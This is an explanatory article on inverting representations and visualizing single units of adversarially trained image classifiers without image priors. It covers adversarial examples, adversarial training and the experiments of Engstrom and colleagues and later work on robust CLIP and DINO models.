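# Inverting representations and visualizing features of adversarially trained networks without image priors

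## What are representation inversion and feature visualization, and why do ordinary networks need added priors?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "bell pepper". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which process the image through many layers of simple operations. These operations use adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from labelled photographs. To study what happens between the image and the label, researchers set a condition on the network's internal activity and search for an image that meets it. In representation inversion, the image must produce internal activity that matches the activity produced by a given photograph. In feature visualization, the image must make one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible.

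In an ordinary network, both searches find images that meet the condition, often almost exactly, but look like noise or like the picture the search started from. The usual fix is to add an image prior, which is any outside assumption about what images look like. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT (2019) found that networks trained to withstand small worst-case changes to their input give recognizable images in both searches without an added prior.

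### The two searches

The last step of a classifier is simple enough to write out. Let $x$ be an image, and let $R(x)$, its representation, be the vector of activations that the network computes for $x$ at the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant:

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot R(x) + b_c$$

All the earlier layers compute $R(x)$, and this linear readout turns it into an answer. Each coordinate $R(x)_i$ is a unit, or neuron. Convolutional layers apply the same filter at every position of the image, and researchers usually group all the positions of one filter into a channel. The representation is far smaller than the image. For example, CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, takes in colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and has 4,096 units in its penultimate layer. Different images must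 therefore share a representation, and inversion can at best return one of them.

Inversion needs two images. The researcher computes the representation of a target image $x_2$ and holds it fixed, then picks a seed image $x_1$, either another photograph or random noise. The search looks for the change $\delta$ to the seed that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \| R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \|_2$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. A single step goes like this. The program passes the current image through the network, reads off its representation and measures how far that vector lies from $R(x_2)$. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, then yields the gradient: for each pixel value, how fast the distance would grow if that value rose slightly. The program shifts every pixel value a little in the opposite direction and starts again. The weights stay frozen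 throughout, and only the image changes.

Feature visualization drops the target. It starts from a seed image $x_0$ and looks for

$$\max_{\delta} \; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

for one chosen unit $i$. The program passes the image through the network, takes the gradient of that single activation with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels up the gradient instead of down. With a step size $\eta$ found by trial, the update is $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \partial R(x_t)_i / \partial x_t$. The search ends after a set number of steps or once the activation passes a threshold. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the method to Erhan, Bengio and others, who introduced it as "activation maximization", and compare it to a classic experiment of the 1950s in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat and found a cell in its visual cortex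 that fires for a bar of light at certain orientations.

Another way to study a unit is to find the existing photographs that activate it most. But if one of them shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The most informative image also may not exist in any collection. An image built from scratch avoids both problems, provided that a person can recognize what is in it.

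### What a standard network returns

A standard network is one trained only on unperturbed images. Engstrom and colleagues ran the inversion search on such networks, using randomly drawn pairs of photographs as seed and target. The search brought the seed's representation very close to the target's but barely changed the image, which a person would still recognize as the seed. For these networks, $R(x)$ is therefore not a list of the features a person notices in an image. If it were, the resulting image and the target would look alike in those respects, but they have nothing visible in common.

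Feature visualization fails in much the same way. Nguyen and colleagues started from random noise and maximized CaffeNet's output for "bell pepper". The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but the image showed no pepper, only high-frequency patterns with values jumping from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got similar noise even after carefully tuning the step size. They attribute it partly to the architecture. Many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring values to shrink the image, and each of these layers adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient during backpropagation. After long runs, some of what the unit detects in real photographs is visible under the noise. They do not claim to explain the patterns fully, but they link them closely to adversarial examples.

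An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only very slightly from one the network classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label for a given photograph and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label, and they succeeded on every sample they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

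Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this with a short calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input changes by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs and a change of 0.007 in each, the sum rises by about 1,050 times the average weight size. Random changes of the same size are equally likely to raise or lower the sum, so their expected effect is zero. A real network is not linear, but they argued that common designs are linear enough for the effect to carry over. Their evidence was a one-step attack that moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign and reliably fools a wide variety of models.

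Adversarial examples explain why both searches fail. An attacker and a researcher visualizing a unit use nearly the same method, following the gradient of some function of the network with respect to the pixels. The attacker deliberately keeps the change small, while the researcher gets a small change without asking for one, because in a standard network thousands of coordinated, invisible pixel changes meet the objective long before the image has to contain an object. Engstrom's image pairs are adversarial examples aimed at the representation. Because the readout is linear, an altered seed with nearly the target's $R(x)$ also receives nearly the target's class scores.

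### Inversion with a natural-image prior

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, dealt with the problem by adding a regularizer, a term in the search objective that enforces an image prior. Apart from a scaling constant, they minimized

$$\frac{\|R(x)-R(x_2)\|_2^2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2^2} \;+\; \lambda_\alpha \|x\|_\alpha^\alpha \;+\; \lambda_V \sum_{p} \left( h_p^2 + v_p^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

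starting from random noise, with $R$ standing for the activations at whichever layer they wanted to invert. The first term is the inversion objective, rescaled so that layers of different sizes are comparable. The second is a norm penalty. With the exponent $\alpha$ set to 6 it hardly touches moderate pixel values and punishes extreme ones severely, which keeps the image within a normal range of brightness. The third is total variation. For each pixel $p$, $h_p$ and $v_p$ are the differences in value between that pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. The term adds up these differences over the whole image and so favours smooth patches over speckle. With $\beta = 1$ the reconstructions had isolated spikes. Raising $\beta$ to 2 removed the spikes and washed out the edges.

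Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of the 20 layers of an AlexNet-type network for 100 photographs not used in its training. The first few layers were close to an invertible code of the image, and all the convolutional layers produced photographically faithful pictures, though these grew fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers near the end produced arrangements of parts that were similar but not identical to those in the original, and sometimes several copies of an object at different places and sizes. Some visual elements were still identifiable at the last layer, which has only 1,000 numbers, one per class. The codes even preserved distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the network's classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that very deep layers still carry visual information. This seems sound, because a prior that favors smooth patches and moderate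 brightness cannot by itself produce a recognizable object such as a flamingo.

The inverted images still depended on the prior to look natural. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error as the distance between the representations of the original and reconstructed images, divided by the typical distance between the representations of different photographs. At the last layer, the error averaged 5.3% with the weakest smoothness penalty and 8.5% with one a hundred times stronger. They still chose the stronger penalty for the deep layers because its images were easier to interpret. When they lowered the penalty much further, the inversions remained very accurate but barely resembled natural images.

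*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), a longer follow-up, puts inversion and activation maximization into one framework, where changing the loss term turns one search into the other. It also reports a study in which 13 people, none of them familiar with this line of research, chose the more interpretable of two inversions made with different amounts of regularization. At all four layers tested, they preferred some regularization to none, and for very deep layers they strongly favoured heavy regularization. The study is small, with 25 source photographs, but its result agrees with other work in the field.

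### Measuring a reconstruction

Mahendran and Vedaldi scored their inversions by distance between representations because they wanted to find images that differ from the original but have the same representation in the network's later layers. Measuring how closely a recovered image resembles the original to a person requires comparing the images themselves. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts the average squared difference between corresponding pixels into decibels, with higher values for closer images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead of single pixels, and is also higher for closer images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a trained network and takes a weighted distance between the resulting activations, so lower values mean closer images. In a two-alternative forced choice, a person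 sees a reference image and two candidates and must choose the candidate closer to the reference.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS and tested it against about 484,000 forced-choice judgments on small image patches. Distances in network activations agreed with people far better than PSNR or SSIM did. PSNR penalizes blur too little, because blur changes the look of an image a great deal but its pixel values only a little. LPIPS shares a weakness that Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in network-based distances in 2014. A person cannot tell an adversarial example from the original image, but the network's activations for the two are far apart. An LPIPS score is therefore less trustworthy for images produced by gradient search through a network than for images with ordinary blur or compression.

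### Families of image prior

Total variation is one of many frequency penalties that discourage rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Instead of adding a term to the objective, a program can blur the image slightly after each step. Olah and colleagues note that blurring penalizes higher spatial frequencies more strongly. Edges are also high-frequency, so the penalty removes them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions and spares the boundaries between them, does somewhat better.

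Another method applies a small random transformation to the image before each step, shifting it by a few pixels, rotating it by a few degrees or rescaling it slightly, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Adversarial noise mostly does not survive because it depends on the exact alignment of pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted random shifts, or jitter, from earlier work at Google and found that they produced larger and crisper structures, especially in activation maximization.

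Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced a Fourier parameterization, which adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies that add up to an image, whereas earlier methods adjusted the pixels. It scales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and separates the colour channels using correlations measured on the training photographs. In principle this changes only the route to the best possible image, but the route matters because the search never gets to the end and there are many local optima on the way. They could not say whether the method merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer, though it did reduce high-frequency patterns with every other regularizer switched off. Their published images combine it with transformations at each of 2,560 steps: padding, jitter of up to 16 pixels, rescaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees and a second jitter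 of up to 8 pixels.

The strongest priors are learned through training. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image, and searched over the code instead of the pixels. The generator had been trained to reconstruct photographs from CaffeNet's activations, partly using feedback from a second network trained to distinguish its output from real photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet, the collection of over a million labelled images on which most of these classifiers are trained. Because of this training, the generator produces photograph-like images throughout the search. The results were the most realistic that the method had yet produced, with natural colours and coherent objects. Quality was best when the network under study was CaffeNet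 and dropped for more distant architectures such as GoogLeNet and ResNet. This may be because the generator was fitted to CaffeNet, or because it is harder to pass gradients through deeper networks.

A learned decoder applies the same idea to inversion. It is a second network trained to map representations to images in one pass. This is much faster than searching for an image, but Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that the decoder may return a kind of average of the many images that share a representation.

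### What the priors cost

A prior makes an image readable by supplying part of it, and the viewer cannot tell which part. For example, with hand-built priors, images for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output often contain several scattered pieces of pepper. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ask whether the network learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local cues such as shiny green skin. They add that searching pixel by pixel could equally have caused the scattering. Searches through a generator produce coherent objects. The 2016 paper took this as a sign that networks do capture global structure, and it argues that the structure does not come from the generator. But a generator trained on photographs of whole objects will tend to draw whole objects whichever network guides it, so the images alone cannot show whether the network learned that structure.

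With a simple prior, it is easier to infer which parts of an image come from the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green areas in some of their inversions and could argue that these probably came from the network, since their smoothness penalty treats all colour channels alike. Such reasoning is harder with a generator that has millions of weights. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) say it is impossible to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. They also report that the more faithful, hand-built methods fail on large modern classifiers no matter how many transformations are added, so they propose a new parameterization.

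Selecting images is also a problem. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried many random settings of their method and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was. Researchers therefore can't use activation, the quantity the search maximizes, to decide which image to trust, and they choose by eye. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes regularization as a "pre-interpretation", made before anyone interprets the image. Priors have nevertheless remained the usual remedy. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) still presents total variation, blur, jitter and bilateral filters as the way to make activation maximization work.

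### Adversarial training

All these methods constrain the search and leave the network unchanged. Mahendran and Vedaldi briefly raised the opposite possibility in 2015, suggesting that a more regular representation might not suffer from adversarial noise. Adversarial training produces something like such a representation, although its developers were thinking of security and accuracy. In the early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, half of the training loss came from ordinary images and half from images altered by their one-step attack. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also noted that the trained network's weights had become more localized and easier to interpret.

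The form in general use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label of image $x$, and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives standard training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the program approximates the solution by projected gradient descent. It takes several gradient steps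 on the pixels to raise the loss, and whenever a step leaves the permitted region, it moves the image back to the nearest point inside. It then updates the weights on the altered image. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from many random starting points reached very similar loss values, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher ones.

The size of the change that a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ allows depends on the norm. Mądry's group limited the change to each pixel value separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Engstrom and colleagues limited the straight-line length of the whole change (the $\ell_2$ norm) to 3.0, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and used seven attack steps per image. A person would take little notice of a change of length 3.0, whether it is spread out or concentrated. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it moves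 each value by less than 0.008, or about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Concentrated, it could switch nine values from zero to full intensity and leave the rest unchanged.

A network trained in this way is called robust, and it gains stability at the expense of accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' robust version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, labelled 57.90% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard version. Under attack at radius 3.0, the robust network labelled 35.16% correctly and the standard one 0.13%.

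## Can an image be recovered from a robust network's representation by plain gradient descent?

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same inversion search on standard and robust networks. On a robust network, the search returns an image that resembles the target. On a standard network, it matches the target's representation while hardly changing the seed. This is a more thorough failure than an ordinary adversarial example, which only has to push one wrong class score above the others. Here the whole vector of activations comes close to that of an unrelated photograph, so a program that uses the vector for another task, such as finding similar pictures, will also treat the two images as nearly the same.

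### The networks

Engstrom and colleagues trained robust ResNet-50 networks on two versions of ImageNet. Most of their pictures come from Restricted ImageNet, which takes 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and merges them into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. More than half of the 203 are dog breeds. They used this easier dataset because robust training on all of ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of computation. They repeated the inversions on the full ImageNet and describe the results as nearly identical.

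During training, the attack on each image started at a random point within the permitted radius and took steps of length 0.5. On Restricted ImageNet, the standard network had the same architecture, batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of passes through the data (110) as the robust one, so the attack was the only planned difference between them. On the full ImageNet, the standard network was a pretrained model from the PyTorch library, so that comparison is a little less controlled.

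The table shows the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly. The attacks had a radius of 3.0 and took 20 steps, and increasing this to 100 steps made little difference. Engstrom and colleagues included VGG16, an older architecture, because its representations were known to be better behaved than those of other standard networks.

| Network | Restricted ImageNet, unaltered | Restricted ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
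|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG16 | 98.22 | 2.17 | 73.36 | 0.35 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 98.01 | 4.74 | 76.13 | 0.13 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 92.39 | 81.91 | 57.90 | 35.16 |

Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by less than six percentage points on the nine broad classes and by about 18 points on the full thousand ImageNet classes. The robust ImageNet network is therefore a rather poor classifier, but its representations can be inverted about as well as those of the nine-class network.

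### The search step by step

The group published its code in a software library called robustness. The library's tutorial, *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, walks through an inversion on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the same settings that the paper lists for ImageNet. The seed is a grey image with faint Gaussian noise, in which each pixel value is 0.5 plus a random number with a standard deviation of 0.05. At step $t$, the program computes a gradient $g_t$ and updates the image $x_t$ as follows:

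$$g_t = \nabla_x \frac{\|R(x_t)-R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(x_t - \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right)$$

The loss is the distance between the two representations, divided by the length of the target's representation. Dividing by this length makes losses comparable between targets but doesn't change the path of the search, because the program rescales every gradient to length 1. Clipping resets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

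A step of length 1, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each pixel value by about 0.0026, less than the 1/255 spacing between levels in an image file. The search takes 10,000 of these steps. The settings also cap the distance from the seed at 1,000, but this limit never applies because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart (the square root of 150,528, the number of pixel values). The loss contains no smoothness penalty, and the program does not blur or jitter the image or draw it with a generator.

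The code differs slightly from textbook gradient descent in two ways, neither of which uses any information about what photographs look like. First, the activations of the last layer pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Wherever the output is zero, the gradient is zero too, so it can't guide the search toward switching on a unit that is off. The documentation of the robustness library describes a "fake ReLU", which computes the normal output but lets the gradient through unchanged in the backward pass. Second, the program returns the best image it has found, even if it isn't the last one, because steps of a fixed length can overshoot the minimum.

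The tutorial also shows how to run the search on Fourier coefficients and notes that this tends to give nicer-looking images, so the choice of parameterization still makes some difference on a robust network. The paper uses the settings of the pixel version.

### What "approximately invertible" can mean

ResNet-50 takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, each with a 7 by 7 grid of activations, and the representation keeps only the average of each grid. This leaves 2,048 numbers, one for every 73.5 pixel values.

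Exact inversion is therefore impossible. For very small changes to an image, $R$ behaves like a matrix with 2,048 rows and 150,528 columns. Such a matrix maps at least 148,480 independent directions to zero, so a small change to the image in any of these directions leaves the representation the same, to a first approximation. The representation also has too few bits to distinguish all possible images. At 8 bits per value, an image has 1,204,224 bits, while 2,048 activations at the usual 32 bits each have 65,536.

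Photographs, however, are a tiny fraction of all possible images. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated how many independent variables are needed to describe ImageNet's photographs. They measured the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. If the data vary in $d$ independent ways, the number of neighbours within a given radius grows as the $d$th power of that radius, so the rate of growth gives an estimate of $d$. For ImageNet they got between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted. As a check, they applied the method to artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

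The method assumes that photographs lie on or near a smooth surface in the space of all images, which Pope and colleagues acknowledge is controversial. But even if their estimate for ImageNet were ten times too low, 2,048 numbers could in principle be enough to tell photographs apart. The search, however, is not restricted to photographs. Each photograph shares its representation with a vast number of other images, most of which are not photographs, and on a standard network the search ends at one of these.

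Engstrom and colleagues call robust representations approximately invertible, meaning that images with similar representations have similar content and that an image's main features are easy to recover from its representation. The weak reading of this claim is that gradient descent from an ordinary seed ends at an image that looks like the target. The strong reading is that every image with nearly the target's representation looks like the target. The dimension count is compatible with both readings, because the 148,480 directions might all be changes that a person would not notice or care about. Most of the experiments test only the weak reading.

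The amount of compression also depends on image size. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels with three color channels, or 3,072 values, so the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 compress them by only a third. Successful inversion in the tutorial is therefore much less surprising than it would be on ImageNet.

### The recovered images

For the basic experiment, Engstrom and colleagues drew both seeds and targets at random from the test images. On the robust network, the search produced images that shared the target's high-level features but weren't exact copies. This worked from any starting photograph and from Gaussian noise. On the standard network, searches that started from noise gave nothing meaningful either.

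The searches that start from noise are more informative, because a photograph used as a seed could contribute a plausible background or a patch of fur to the result. Noise contains nothing recognizable, so the visible content must come from the target's 2,048 activations and the network's weights.

The images were drawn at random, so cherry-picking is not a concern, but the evidence is still a small number of pictures that readers must judge by eye. The paper gives no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS scores for its reconstructions and no count of failures. It also prints each target beside its reconstruction, and viewers can recognize an image more easily when they already know what it should show. Other researchers later ran formal tests with human judges.

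### Staying close to the seed

One experiment does come with a measurement. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with a limit $r$ on how far the image could move from the seed, and recorded how closely it could then match the target's representation:

$$D(r) = \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \frac{\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}$$

The values of $r$ range from about 2 to about 500. At $r = 0$ the image cannot change, so $D$ is the starting distance between the two representations. Once $r$ is as large as the distance between the two photographs, the target itself is within reach, so the true minimum is zero for any network. The networks can therefore differ only in how early the curve falls as $r$ increases.

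On the standard network, the search got close to the target's representation without moving far from the seed. On the robust network, it got that close only when $r$ was far beyond the training radius of 3.0. A change of length 8 spread evenly over the image moves each pixel value by about 5 on the 0–255 scale. A change of length 32 moves each value by about 21, and a change of length 128 by about 84, a third of the full range.

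Adversarial training requires stable predictions only within 3.0 of each training image. If it had no other effect, a search with a limit of 6 or 10 should find a standard network's invisible shortcuts just outside that radius. The search does not find them, so this stability alone cannot explain the inversions. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that, for a robust network, similar content may be necessary for similar representations, which is the strong reading.

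The curve alone does not establish that much. Gradient descent gives only an upper bound on $D(r)$, because the search can fail to find a nearby image with the target's representation even when one exists. Pixel values can also change a lot without changing the content, as when a whole photograph is darkened.

The images from this experiment help with the second problem. Engstrom and colleagues show results with the change to the starting image limited to 2, 8, 32 and 128, and salient features of the target appear even when the limit is too tight for a close match. At least part of a small change therefore goes into depicting parts of the target, whereas on a standard network a change of similar size can match the representation without depicting anything.

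### Unseen classes and abstract patterns

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the robust Restricted ImageNet network, trained on nine groups of animals, records only what helps tell those groups apart. Starting from Gaussian noise, they inverted its representations of photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine groups and of random kaleidoscope patterns. The results consistently resembled the targets, and the researchers conclude that robust representations capture general features of images, not just those specific to the classification task.

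The photographs are a fairly easy test. Pictures of dogs and birds also contain grass, water, furniture and people, so much of this material had already appeared in the training images. The kaleidoscope patterns are a harder test because they contain no natural objects, and the arrangement of their shapes doesn't obviously help distinguish a crab from a turtle.

But Mahendran and Vedaldi had already shown this kind of generality with a standard network, using their smoothness penalty to recover distinctive features of an abstract pattern. The new result is that a robust network doesn't require such a penalty.

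### Images between two photographs

Inversion also makes it possible to construct images that lie between two photographs. For a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, Engstrom and colleagues mixed the two representations in that proportion and searched for an image to match the mixture:

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \left\| \lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda) R(x_2) - R(x) \right\|_2$$

Setting $\lambda$ to $0, 1/T, 2/T, \dots, 1$ gives a sequence of $T+1$ images from $x_2$ to $x_1$. The settings are the same as for ordinary inversion, except that each search starts from a blend of the two photographs' pixel values.

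In a pixel blend, both photographs look half transparent, as in a double exposure. On the robust network, the search removed this ghosting and produced plausible intermediate images. On the standard network, the results still looked much like the initial blends. This test is harder than plain inversion in that a mixture of two representations need not be the representation of any real photograph. It is also easier in that the seed already contains both photographs, so the search has to rearrange visible material instead of recovering it from noise. The images were again judged plausible by eye.

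Generative adversarial networks, which learn to turn random codes into realistic images, could already interpolate between images, but only ones the generator can produce. The inversion method can interpolate between any two photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues also contrast their results with networks that are exactly invertible by design. These have as many outputs as inputs and lose no information, so every pixel can be recovered. But earlier researchers found that interpolating between these networks' representations does not give meaningful intermediate images. A network can preserve an image perfectly even when distances between its representations have little to do with what the images show. Interpolation can reveal this problem, which recovering single images cannot.

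### Other architectures and norms

All these experiments use one architecture, ResNet-50, and one type of adversarial training, with changes limited to an $\ell_2$ length of 3.0. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, changed both. They worked with CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors, or embeddings. Starting from existing CLIP models, they trained the part that processes images further on ImageNet, against an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. One of their training methods uses no labels. For each image $x$, it minimizes

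$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \right\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the original image encoder and $\phi$ is the one in training. The attack tries to push the new embedding of the altered image as far as possible from the original embedding of the unaltered one, and training pulls it back. Mądry's version of adversarial training protects the predicted label, whereas this one protects the embedding directly.

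To invert an embedding, Croce and colleagues started from a noisy grey image and changed it to maximize the cosine similarity between its embedding and the target's, which compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. The original CLIP model gave uninterpretable images. With a robust version built on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional architecture, they recovered subjects, colours and layout quite accurately, and even small details such as text. The embedding has only 640 numbers, less than a third as many as ResNet-50's representation. A second robust version, trained with class labels, gave slightly sharper images.

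Croce and colleagues also inverted a robust version of DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels or captions. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches before processing it. The recovered images showed the features of the originals, so the effect extends beyond convolutional networks. However, the images often had a visible pattern of squares, which Croce and colleagues think probably comes from the patches.

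Croce and colleagues also ran the search from different random seeds. The images recovered for the same target had the same content and differed mainly by small shifts or a left-right flip. This gives some idea of what images that share an embedding look like on a robust network, although it covers only those that gradient descent reaches.

Other researchers have used the method to create images for experiments on human peripheral vision. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) used the MIT group's published code to start from noise and match each image's representation to a photograph's at the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50.

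*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses inversion as a diagnostic test on networks trained by adversarial distillation, in which an already trained "teacher" helps make a "student" network robust. The study inverts the student's penultimate layer from random noise, using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size separately for each pixel value. Reconstruction quality varied sharply with the target image. Images that the study classes as learnable came back with clear object shapes, which it takes as a sign that the student relies on robust features for them. Because quality can vary this much between images on a single network, the few examples in the 2019 paper are not enough to show how often inversion fails.

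## What appears when single units of a robust network are maximized without a regularizer?

Many more images meet the condition for feature visualization than for inversion, because feature visualization involves only one of the 2,048 activations in a ResNet-50's representation. The adversarial training objective also does not require a single unit to represent something a person can name. A recognizable result would therefore be evidence about the unit as well as the search.

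### What units respond to before and after adversarial training

Two years before the MIT experiments, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, studied the same question with altered photographs instead of synthesized images. Earlier researchers had collected the photographs that most activate each unit and found units that seemed to detect objects or their parts. Dong's group tested whether these units still seemed to do so when shown adversarial images. They made ten adversarial versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each targeting a different one of the ten labels that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together rated least likely. For each unit, they compared the 1% of real photographs that activated it most with the top 1% of the 500,000 adversarial images.

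One unit in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in real photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded most to various objects that the attack had made the network label as birds, and it did not respond to altered photographs of actual birds. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units respond to whatever patches lead the network to a particular label, rather than detecting objects.

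To test this across many units, they compared the classes in the two sets of top images. Let $p_j$ be the share of class $j$ among a unit's top real photographs and $q_j$ its share among the top adversarial images, counted by what the images really show. The similarity is

$$\frac{p^{T} C q}{\sqrt{p^{T} C p}\,\sqrt{q^{T} C q}}, \qquad C_{jk} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{jk}^2}{2}\right)$$

where $d_{jk}$ is the distance between two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. Two kinds of cat that are 2 steps apart count as 0.14 of a match, while a cat and a dog 4 steps apart count as almost nothing. In the standard networks, the more specific a unit looked on real photographs, the lower this similarity was. When the researchers counted adversarial images by the attacker's target label instead, the pattern reversed.

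They then trained the networks further with a loss that has three parts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(x^*, y) + 0.1\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\|_2^2$$

Here $x^*$ is an adversarial version of photograph $x$, and $\phi$ is the activations of the last convolutional layer. The last term penalizes differences between the activations for $x$ and $x^*$, because units' activations can change even when the predicted label does not. After this training, the real and adversarial images that most activated a unit showed similar things, even for the most specific units. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

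The test was mild because the researchers tested the retrained networks on adversarial images made to fool the original ones. When they attacked the retrained networks directly, with a single step that changed each pixel value by 5 on the 0–255 scale, these networks labelled only 4% to 10% of the images correctly. Ranking existing images also does not show what a gradient search would produce.

### Maximizing one unit

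Engstrom and colleagues ran that search on their robust ResNet-50, starting from randomly chosen photographs and from noise. The search adds no penalty, blur or jitter. It takes 200 steps of length 1 up the gradient of the chosen activation, compared with 10,000 steps for inversion, so it can move the image a distance of at most 200, about half the greatest possible distance between two images of this size.

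Easily recognizable patterns appeared, and a given unit produced the same pattern whatever the seed, so the pattern did not come from the seed.

The patterns in the synthesized images could still be artifacts of the gradient search, so Engstrom and colleagues compared the images with real photographs. For two randomly chosen units, they maximized the activation from a plain grey seed and printed the result next to the three test photographs with the highest activation and the three with the lowest. The pattern in each synthesized image also appeared in the top photographs. Those photographs were not produced by gradient search, so the match is good evidence that the unit responds to the pattern. The paper shows images for many more units but doesn't report how many were recognizable.

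Each unit in the layer is an average over a 7 by 7 grid, so an image scores higher if the pattern that activates the unit appears at all 49 positions than if it appears once. Maximizing the unit therefore favors images filled with copies, and the number of copies is not evidence that the network is tuned to photographs containing several objects.

### Comparison with standard networks

On standard ResNet-50 and VGG16 networks, the same search easily raised the activation, but the images looked meaningless. Many still resembled the seed, and those that changed more contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out.

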